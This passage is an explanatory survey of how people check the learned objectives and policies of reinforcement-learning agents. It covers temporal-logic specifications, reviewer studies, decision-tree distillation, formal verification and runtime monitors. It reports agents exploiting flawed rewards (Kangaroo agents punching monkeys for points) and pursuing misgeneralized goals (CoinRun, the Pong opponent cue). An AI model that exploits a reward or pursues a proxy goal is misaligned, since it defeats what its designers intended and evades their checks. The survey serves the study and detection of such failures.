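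Hurley and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having the machine show a varied set of runs that barely satisfy the specification. Software can find these runs by minimizing robustness. For the parcel formula, such a run might pass a person at 1.1 metres and come within 0.9 metres of the dock only at the last step, which gives a robustness of 0.1. A reviewer who sees this run may realize that one metre is too close.

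Runs that barely satisfy the formula are good for finding badly placed thresholds, but low robustness will not reveal a missing condition. The run that loses its parcel can still have the highest robustness possible for this formula. Runs that differ from the demonstrations are better for finding missing conditions.

Neither search detects when a formula is too strict. To detect this, the solver has to look for runs that violate the formula but closely resemble the demonstrations, such as the one in which a dock worker takes the parcel at step 4.

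Engineers have used this kind of search on real specifications. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving systems, describes hazardous traffic situations. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) used a program called STL Debugger to translate 24 of the standard's highway scenarios into STL. The program can evaluate all or any part of a formula on a given signal. It can also construct a signal that satisfies the formula, which the user then compares with what they meant.

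One of the researchers' early formulas for "danger" was too loose. The program constructed a signal that satisfied it even though the two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other, so the researchers eventually defined danger by an established measure of the safe distance between moving vehicles.

Reimann and colleagues report that the program helped them despite their background in logic. Some of them had developed the program, and they did not compare their work with that of a group without it. They were debugging formulas they had written themselves, which is easier than checking one that an algorithm has extracted. Their account shows that the method can expose real errors, but not how often it does.

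A check that finds no fault is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. If 1 per cent of the runs that satisfy a formula are unacceptable, a random sample of 60 of those runs will include an unacceptable one only 45 per cent of the time. A directed search should do better, but only for the kinds of failure that its designer thought to look for.

### Visible formulas and unnoticed errors

Reviewers could also read the formula while they judge the runs, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting it.

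In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The simpler version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. At New York prices, it added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

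Participants who saw this simple formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But in three of the four experiments, participants who saw a formula corrected the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who did not see one.

The exception was the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the model had distracted people from the details of the apartment.

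The participants were members of the public, and pricing an apartment differs from validating a specification. Still, both changes would be easy to copy. Reviewers could write down what the robot must do and must never do before they see the formula, and software could flag what is unusual about each run. The evidence for the warning message is stronger, because the experimenters assigned it at random within one experiment. The apparent benefit of making an estimate first comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

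The form of a formula can also affect how well people use it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules defined. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both food and medicine and in all three tasks.

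An algorithm that shortens a formula by naming a recurring part may therefore make the formula harder to use. The parcel specification might define "clear" as "more than a metre from people, with nobody ahead in the corridor" and then use that word four times. The formula is shorter, but the reader has to remember a new concept. In the task that Lage and colleagues called verification, participants checked a single recommendation against the rules. The study's results apply directly to judging one run, but only by analogy to judging a whole specification.

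### Automatic tests come first

Some faults in a specification can be found without knowing the intent behind it, so a machine can check for them before a person spends time on the review. Formal methods has four standard tests of this kind.

| Test | What it establishes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | at least one run satisfies the formula | the dock is ten metres away and the robot can cover only four in the time allowed |
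| Vacuity | the formula does not hold for a trivial reason | "whenever the robot carries a parcel, it moves slowly" holds for a robot that never picks one up |
| Consistency | all the requirements can hold together | one rule keeps the robot a metre from people and another makes it hand over the parcel at half a metre |
| Realisability | the robot can satisfy the formula whatever others do | "always more than a metre from people" fails if somebody walks up to the robot |

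A solver could have identified the specifications that no plan could satisfy. Siu and colleagues' participants would then only have had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the remaining specifications would win, but the bias towards approval did the most harm in that decision.

The experts who worked on ISO 34502 initially missed vacuity in their own formulas. Most of the early formulas were trivially true of certain recordings, including some in which the vehicles were in danger from the start. This is partly because of how "until" is defined. "Safe until danger arises" is true of a recording that begins in danger, because there is no earlier moment at which the vehicles would have to be safe. Reimann and colleagues corrected this by also requiring that there be no hazard for a set time at the start.

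They also tested their formulas on recordings of traffic on German motorways. In 32,398 of the recorded runs, danger arose between vehicles. The formulas that followed the standard matched 74 per cent of these runs, and a small extension raised this to 96 per cent. Testing a learned objective in a similar way, on acceptable behaviour that the algorithm never saw during extraction, could show whether the objective is too strict.

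A test of a formula needs correct answers that don't depend on the formula. Reimann and colleagues report no false positives, but explain that none were possible, because the definition of danger they used to sort the recordings was also part of every formula.

A specification can pass all four tests in the table and still be wrong. The parcel formula has no term for the parcel, but it passes all of them if people in the building stand still and leave the robot a clear route.

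### Comparing candidates

A reviewer can simply approve a single specification, but has to choose when shown two candidates, and the differences between them show where to look. But on the page, the parcel formula and its version with "until" look as if they mean the same thing.

A solver can look for a run on which the two formulas disagree, as in Roy and Huang's queries. Here, it finds a run in which the robot reaches the dock at step 2 and bumps into a worker at step 3. A reviewer who finds this run unacceptable has chosen the stricter formula, perhaps without reading either one.

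Reimann and colleagues applied the same idea to revising formulas. They had STL Debugger construct signals that satisfied the old version of a formula but not the new one, and they say that comparing versions this way sped up their work.

However, comparison is only a proposed safeguard against the bias towards approval, since neither of the STL experiments tested it. Reviewers might also develop a new bias, such as always preferring the stricter formula because it seems safer.

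Comparison also cannot reveal an error that both candidates share. If neither formula mentions the parcel, the reviewer will choose the better of two bad objectives. The reviewer must therefore be able to reject both, and the candidates should come from methods that make different mistakes. For example, comparing a short formula with a tight one may reveal a missing condition.

### Reviewers who know the domain and look for failures

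A reviewer has to know what belongs in a formula to notice that something is missing. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who know the robot's domain, and also people such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve finding cases that meet the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. They also suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, but all of these ideas are still proposals.

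Their data weakly suggest that background matters. In the control group, participants with more experience in science and engineering tended to score higher (correlation 0.60, $p$ = 0.03), but this result missed the stricter threshold of 0.016 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. The group was also small, and general experience in science and engineering is different from knowing a particular job.

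The apartment study gives an informal example of reviewers using a formula to look for a model's flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their own model's formula that it would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they couldn't see. Many participants saw the same formula but were asked to estimate prices, and they corrected the error less than people who had no formula. The researchers were also experts who had built the model, so the difference in aims is only one possible explanation.

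Training probably needs feedback to keep people engaged. Of the 14 participants in Hurley and colleagues' study who said they were confused or frustrated, eight were in the group that had to draw example runs without feedback, five were in the control group, and only one was in the group whose runs the software checked.

A team could train reviewers and measure their accuracy at the same time by mixing specifications with known faults into the ones they check. It might delete one clause from a specification that has worked well for years and see which reviewers notice. The results would show how often each reviewer approves valid and invalid specifications, the two rates needed to work out how strongly an approval indicates that a specification is valid. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so the estimates could overstate reviewers' accuracy.

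### Questions whose answers limit the error

Reviewers usually choose what to check, so a good result is weak evidence about what they left out. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a short list of questions that would be enough to test whether a robot's values align with a person's, like a driving test that the person could give to any robot. The robot answers the questions, and the person's own values determine the correct answers.

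They call a robot's policy $\pi'$ *$\epsilon$-value aligned* with a person whose reward function is $R$ if, in every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi'}_R(s)\;\le\;\epsilon$$

The first term is the highest expected total reward from that state, by the person's own standard. The second is the total that the robot's policy would earn. A good test uses as few questions as possible while keeping both the chance that a misaligned robot passes and the chance that an aligned robot fails below chosen limits.

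The parcel robot with a two-term reward shows how a few answers can be enough. The person puts a weight of 4 on each step close to people, and so prefers the long route (16 steps, none close) to the short one (10 steps, two close). The person can't see the robot's own deductions, which are $a$ for a step and $b$ for a step close to people.

- The person asks whether the robot prefers the long route to the short one. It does if $16a < 10a + 2b$, which means that $b > 3a$.
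- The person asks whether it prefers the long route to the same route with an extra step of waiting. It does if $a > 0$.

If the only options are these routes, with or without waiting, any robot that answers yes to both questions will take the long route without waiting. The person doesn't need to know $a$ or $b$. The second question matters because a robot with $a = 0$ and a positive $b$ would pass the first but have no reason to arrive.

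Brown and colleagues generalize this. Each preference requires a weighted sum of the robot's reward weights to be positive, and together these inequalities define a region. Brown and colleagues prove that every robot with weights in that region is exactly aligned, then remove redundant inequalities to shorten the test. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, the test needed only two preference questions.

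The proof depends on strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning it always picks the best action for some reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. The robot must also be able to report its weights, rewards, estimates of future reward, or preferences between runs.

A typical policy network only chooses actions, so a person can check it only by asking what the robot would do in particular states. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible under this restriction, because a robot that acts partly at random might give the right answer once and a different one later. They therefore tried several rules of thumb for picking informative states. The most accurate was nearly perfect in their grid worlds, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

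The shared features are another likely point of failure. If the person cares about the parcel and the features include only steps and distances, no question about those features will reveal the problem. Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. They argue that a neural network can supply complex features, that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behaviour and ask for new ones, and that even approximate features may produce a useful test.

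The method was also tested on a simulated driving task, where the person's reward function was inferred from preferences between pairs of runs. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, chosen from 100 preferences. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate. The mathematical limit on the error holds only if the answers that go into the test are reliable.

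### Symbols that match the world

All of these checks assume that the symbols mean what their names suggest. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a boss who says "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*" to someone who knows neither word. The listener can understand the structure of the instruction but can't carry it out. In a specification, the symbols get their meanings from the labelling function, which can be wrong.

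Even a good detector makes many mistakes over a long run. If it is right 99 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the probability that all 100 labels in a run are right is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

To get every label right in 95 per cent of such runs, the detector would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time at each step.

A single detector error can change the verdict on a whole run. One false detection of a person nearby violates "always more than a metre from people", and one false detection of the dock satisfies "eventually at the dock". If the dock detector fires by mistake on 1 per cent of steps, a robot that never goes near the dock will get credit for arriving in 63 per cent of 100-step runs.

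Repeated readings help if their errors are independent. If the robot takes three readings at each step and uses the majority label, the chance that all 100 labels are right rises from 37 to 97 per cent. But a camera system that fails to recognize people in wheelchairs will probably fail on all three readings, and at the next step too. A majority vote does not correct these errors, although they affect fewer runs.

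Training an agent on a detector's output can make the detector's errors matter more. Li and colleagues train a detector on recorded runs with correct labels, and then train an agent on rewards calculated from the detector's output. The agent never sees the true labels. If the detector mistakes a patch of grey floor for the dock, an agent that finds the patch receives the reward there and learns to go back. The detector's accuracy on the original recordings may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the trained agent's runs, so a reviewer should check the labels on those runs as well.

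Most published experiments avoid the problem. Li and colleagues note that nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on hand-written detectors that get their information from the simulator. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this information is usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable outside a simulation. They add that reward code can be easy to interpret but is only as reliable as the variables it reads.

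Some systems learn the symbols as well as the objective, so nobody has to write detectors by hand, but the learned symbols have no names. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) use the agent's rewards to train a neural network that sorts observations into symbols and, at the same time, to learn an automaton over those symbols. The designer sets only the number of symbols and automaton states. Their experiments used five symbols, the correct number for the task.

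Dewidar and Umili describe the result as far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, because automata are finite and compact. Their experiments measure how much reward the agents earn, not whether anyone can read the automata. A reader could see that symbol 3 moves the machine from state 1 to state 4, but would have to look at the images that trigger symbol 3 to find out what it stands for. If most of them show the dock, the reader will probably call the symbol "dock". But the network may also respond to a staircase with the same yellow markings, and later readers who see only the name would not know this.

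## Interpreting the objective and interpreting the policy

Even if a specification matches the intent and every symbol in it is grounded correctly, a reader may not know what the trained agent will do. An *interpretable objective* lets a reader work out which behaviour scores well, while an *interpretable policy* lets them work out which action the agent will take in a given state and which features of the state it responds to.

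A readable policy for the parcel robot might include the rule "at a junction, turn towards the red door". The parcel formula does not mention a red door, and the rule does not mention the dock, so someone who reads only one of them cannot tell whether they fit together.

### Readable and opaque combinations

| Objective | Policy | Example | Errors a reader can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| readable | readable | an agent that trained on the score of a video game, with its policy written as a decision tree | faults in either, and mismatches between them |
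| readable | opaque | a neural network that trained on a reward of 10 for reaching a coin | missing conditions and bad thresholds in the objective |
| opaque | readable | a decision tree copied from an agent that trained on a reward network | rules that lead to bad actions, but not where they came from |
| opaque | opaque | the Atari agents that Michaud and colleagues trained on reward networks | only faults that appear in the runs people watch |

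When the objective and the policy are both readable, a reader can work out which one is at fault. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The fault was in the score, because the agents did what it rewarded. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

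When a training run goes badly, the cause is harder to identify without a readable objective. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to learn from a good one.

### A correct objective and a wrong goal

Suppose the dock stood beside a red door in every building where the parcel robot trained. The door would then predict reward as well as the dock itself, like the yellow line in the earlier example. In a building where the only red door leads to a boiler room, the robot may take the parcel there.

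Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. They compare it to the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, since several goals can fit an agent's training just as several reward functions can fit a set of demonstrations. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible in new surroundings. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use those skills to cause very bad outcomes.

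The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so the objective is short, readable and correct. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the far end.

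An agent that cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they also measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin may still have had some influence on it.

Both "go right" and "go to the wall" would explain this behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the *critic*, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

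Other cues can mislead an agent in the same way. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, but its training did not settle whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the line on the way.

In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

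Langosco and colleagues also note that an agent that exploits a badly written objective scores well on that objective, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the correct one. A valid specification can therefore reveal the wrong goal, provided someone uses it to score runs where the dock and the red door are in different places.

### How much variety training needs

Varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins across the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the cheese lay somewhere within a region in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region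 was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small share of varied levels may not be enough. Scale the total reward of a run to lie between 0 and 1. Call a building *distinguishing* if a robot can pursue red doors perfectly there and still fall more than $C$ short of the best possible reward for reaching the dock. In every other building, going to the red door is also the best way to reach the dock. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing buildings in training and $\beta$ the share in use. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem states that if

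$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then training can stop at a policy that pursues red doors perfectly and, in use, falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible reward.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.03$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$. A robot that always goes to red doors loses at most 0.03 in training, which is within the tolerance, but can lose more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, not that training will produce it.

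In their experiments, it often did. A mouse in a grid maze had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of them. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Therefore, no single percentage is safe for every task.

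Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods in which a second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent has high *regret*. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps selecting such levels. If the agent can observe the whole level and training brings its worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the agent will fall at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels covered.

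In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward for each level. When a program calculated this reward exactly, the most flexible method was highly resistant to the problem in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the adversary instead used the highest reward seen so far, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task, because agents rarely earned a high reward there by chance.

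These methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. A valid specification is correct there because it still requires the robot to reach the dock when the red door is somewhere else, but a reward network that learned from typical buildings might not be.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues found a similar problem in Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Their agents received a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle, instead of raw pixels. After training, the researchers converted each policy into a decision tree. In the tree for Pong, the moves depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

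This strategy works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded positions over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 |
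| Human | 14.6 |
| Neural network that sees pixels | 16.4 |
| Decision tree before the correction | 17.2 |
| Decision tree after the correction | 17.5 |

The scores alone gave no sign of a problem. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the neural network and the original tree dropped to about the level of random moves. Saliency maps of the neural networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. Like the maps of learned rewards, they showed what the network was sensitive to but not how it used the information.

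Delfosse and colleagues corrected the tree by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. The new agent could play both versions of the game and performed no worse on the original.

The original agent may have had a wrong goal, or only a wrong cue. Delfosse and colleagues treat the case as a misaligned goal. But an agent that scores no better than chance is not obviously pursuing any goal competently, unless its goal was to keep level with the other paddle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish a shortcut in the goal from a shortcut in the policy, and the Pong agent could be an example of either. Either way, a reader could see the cue in the tree but not in the scoring rules.

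Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in other Atari games. They changed the games in ways that should not make them harder for people, such as stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. They compared agents with human players on 15 games. (The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134.) People improved on 13 games and did worse on two. IMPALA, the most adaptable of the neural-network agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

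The comparison favours the human players somewhat, because they always played the changed game after nearly half an hour of practice on the original. Part of their improvement may come from that practice, but that practice cannot explain why the agents got so much worse. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games. They work from lists of objects, so changes of colour hardly affect them. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, so a policy can be readable and still rely on the wrong cue.

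### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

*Distillation* trains a simpler model to copy a neural network. Delfosse and colleagues used an algorithm called VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. The trained network controls the agent for some runs, and the algorithm records each state with the action the network chose.
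2. The algorithm draws a sample from these records, with a preference for states where a bad action would be costly, and fits a decision tree to it.
3. The tree now controls the agent. The algorithm records the states it reaches, along with the actions the network would have chosen in them, and adds these to the earlier records.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3, and finally keeps the tree that performs best in testing.

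Step 3 is important because a tree that makes a small mistake may reach states that the network never visited. In step 2, the weight of a state $s$ is

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network would earn from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the agent first took action $a$ and the network then took over. If the worst action costs the parcel robot 0.1 in an open corridor and 8 at the top of a staircase, the algorithm is 80 times as likely to pick the record from the staircase.

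VIPER produced decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that earned a perfect reward on three tasks: a version of Atari Pong that supplies the positions of objects, a toy version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. Trees from an earlier method, which ignores how much reward each mistake loses, were about ten times as large.

If the tree controls the robot, people can read the policy that acts, so it doesn't matter how well the tree copies the network. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, every difference between them is a possible error in the explanation. Even rare disagreements add up over a run, as detector errors do. If the two disagree independently on 1 per cent of steps, they agree on every step in only 61 per cent of 50-step runs.

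How often a policy agrees with the network is a poor measure of how much their differences matter. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that differs from the network on a tiny share of steps earns no reward, while another that differs on a large share earns nearly the full reward.

A tree can also have too many rules to read. A binary tree with 999 nodes has 500 leaves, each a separate rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's large trees are explainable, because a computer can always list the tests behind an action, but not interpretable in Lipton's sense of simulatability, because people cannot do the calculation themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance, so smaller trees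 might do as well.

The choice of inputs also matters. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relational inputs such as distance, their decision trees did worse on six of nine games, but neural networks did significantly worse on only one. A tree that tests one number at a time can't calculate a distance from two positions, as a network can.

A readable policy can also be written as a program. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into small programs and found that no one type of policy offers the best balance between interpretability and performance on every task. They assessed interpretability without human readers because studies with people are expensive. This makes it easier to compare many policies, but it does not show that people can predict what an agent will do.

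Distillation can also hide the red-door problem. If the dock and the red door always appeared together, a tree that tests "dock ahead" fits the records as well as one that tests "red door ahead". The algorithm might produce the "dock ahead" tree even though the network responds to the door, and a reader would then approve the explanation of a faulty network. In Pong, the tree happened to use the opponent's paddle position, and the test with the invisible opponent confirmed that the network relied on it too.

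### Proofs, searches and monitors

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because they are easier to verify than neural networks. They proved that one of their trees never loses the toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The proof works in three steps:

1. Assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen. If it always returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from its new position, and the player never loses.
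2. In each region of the state space, both the motion of the ball and the tree's choice of action follow linear rules, so one large logical formula can describe all possible games over 40 steps.
3. A solver searches for a starting position from which the ball does not return. If there is none, the proof is complete.

The solver at first found a game that the tree would lose. The researchers removed this counterexample by making the paddle slightly longer. They could do this because they had designed the game, but a team that finds such a failure in a warehouse robot may have to change the policy.

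A proof of this kind requires equations for how the environment behaves. Bastani and colleagues had none for the original Atari game, so they checked only whether small input changes would alter the tree's action. For the pole on a cart, they describe a proof covering the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

Manganaris and colleagues sort the methods for verifying learned robot policies into several groups. Some methods replace the environment with a simpler model. *Reachability analysis* determines which states the robot could ever enter. *Certificate functions* assign a number to each state to prove a property of every run. For example, if the number is zero only at the goal and keeps falling everywhere else, the robot must approach the goal.

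Scale limits all of these. *Model checking*, the classic technique, explores every possible run of a discrete model. If each variable has ten values, a model with five variables has 100,000 states and one with 20 has $10^{20}$. Bastani and colleagues note that the computation needed to check a certificate function by exhaustive search also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Manganaris and colleagues observe in their survey that the complexity that makes neural policies capable seems to limit how much confidence people can have in them.

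Falsification scales more easily because it only looks for a run that violates the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. For the red-door robot, the search would have to include buildings where the door and the dock are in different places.

*Runtime monitoring* evaluates the specification while the robot is working, so it checks the robot's behavior in the actual building rather than in a model of it. In the boiler-room example, a monitor would report at the deadline that the robot had not reached the dock. The report would come too late for an on-time delivery, but it would show that something is wrong even though the robot is moving smoothly.

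A monitor enforcing a safety rule has to act before the violation. Suppose the distance between the robot and a person can shrink by at most a metre per step, and the robot needs one more step to stop. To keep the distance above 1 metre, the monitor must order a stop as soon as the reading is 3 metres or less. If it waited until 2 metres, a reading of 2.1 metres could fall to 1.1 before the order and to 0.1 before the robot stopped.

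But a limit of 3 metres also interrupts harmless runs. It would have stopped the robot at step 1 of the first parcel trace, even though that trace satisfied the formula. A monitor that predicts people's movements could interrupt fewer runs, but people would then have to trust its predictions. A monitor that uses the same faulty camera as the policy will miss the same people.

### Asking about behaviour in temporal logic

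Temporal logic can also help people explore what an agent does. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets a user specify a kind of behaviour and then watch video clips of the agent doing it. The user chooses conditions for the start of the clip, the end and the part in between from drop-down menus. The system translates these into a formula in LTL for finite traces and uses an automaton to search a library of recorded clips.

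A query with a starting condition $s$, a final condition $e$ and a condition $c$ that holds throughout amounts to

$$s \;\wedge\; G\,c \;\wedge\; F\,(\text{last}\wedge e)$$

where "last" is true only at the final step. In a simulated motorway, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and is behind another car throughout. The menus for this task allow 30,000 different queries. Those for Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, allow almost 11 billion.

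Amitai and colleagues noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user who wants to know why can ask for clips in which the frog moves back even though the road ahead is clear. The clips may suggest an explanation, which the user can test with another query.

Two user studies evaluated the system. In the first, people without expert knowledge could understand queries and write their own. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI had to find faults in agents, and did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips. They also seemed more engaged, and formed their own hypotheses about the agent, which they confirmed or rejected.

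This seems more encouraging than the experiments in which people judged STL specifications, but the task is easier. Users do not have to consider every run that a formula allows, and they can notice a badly written query by watching the clips.

The method is limited to recorded behaviour. If the dock and the red door are together in every clip, a query for runs where they are apart returns nothing. An empty result doesn't show that the agent would behave well in that situation, but the user may learn from it which situation to record next.

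### Specifications inferred from a trained agent

Algorithms that infer a formula from a teacher's demonstrations can also be run on a trained agent's behaviour. The resulting formula describes the recorded runs, although it may look like a readable statement of the agent's goal.

Suppose an algorithm gets 100 training runs of the red-door robot. Both "reach the dock" and "reach the red door" are true of all 100. If a robot moving at random would reach both equally often, the maximum-entropy score from earlier cannot distinguish them. The algorithm might return "reach the dock", which describes the runs correctly and matches the intent, but the robot will still go to the boiler room.

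A tight formula would be more useful here than a short one because it lists everything true of all the runs, including the red door. A reader could then ask for a test in a building without a red door.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to infer goals from behaviour. Given a run $\tau$, the probability that the agent is pursuing the reward function $R$ is

$$p(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\; p(\tau\mid R)\,p(R)$$

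They also calculate how probable the run would be if the agent followed some policy without any goal. In a small grid world, they compared the two explanations for an agent that kept going to the goal's old position. Its run was about eight million times as probable under the explanation with a goal. For an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the explanation without a goal was more probable.

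The only possible goals in this world were the grid squares. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments, sensible prior probabilities are hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. The result also depends on where the researchers observed the agent, since an old position that is also the current one provides no information.

A formula can predict behaviour well without describing its cause. In CoinRun, "go right" predicted what the agent did, but the agent's critic gave the wall the highest value. To find out which cue controls the behaviour, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as they did with the wall in CoinRun and the invisible opponent in Pong. An inferred specification can suggest which changes to try.

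### Reasons to inspect each one

As Ng and Russell argued, an objective is often much shorter than a policy. Michaud and colleagues quote an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but knows where the journey will end. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference in complexity between objectives and policies to grow, because agents' strategies may become much more complicated as the agents improve, while human objectives stay about as complex.

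The example assumes that the friend is driving to the airport. A reader cannot assume that a trained agent is likewise pursuing its stated objective. A short objective can also have consequences that are hard to predict, as the experiments with STL specifications showed.

An objective is also available before training starts, so people can correct it before the agent learns from it. Engineers can reuse the same formula for a wheeled robot and a walking one, even though the two robots' policies may have nothing in common. A fault in the formula may affect every robot trained on it.

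Inspecting the policy can reveal failures that happen during training, such as a misgeneralised goal or a skill the agent never learned. It can also show that a fault in the objective did no harm, as in Michaud and colleagues' grid world with two goals.

It makes sense to check the objective before training and the policy afterwards. Engineers can reuse an approved formula for a new robot as long as the task and setting stay the same. They need to check the policy again whenever they retrain the network, and test it further whenever the robot moves to a building where cues that used to appear together may no longer do so.
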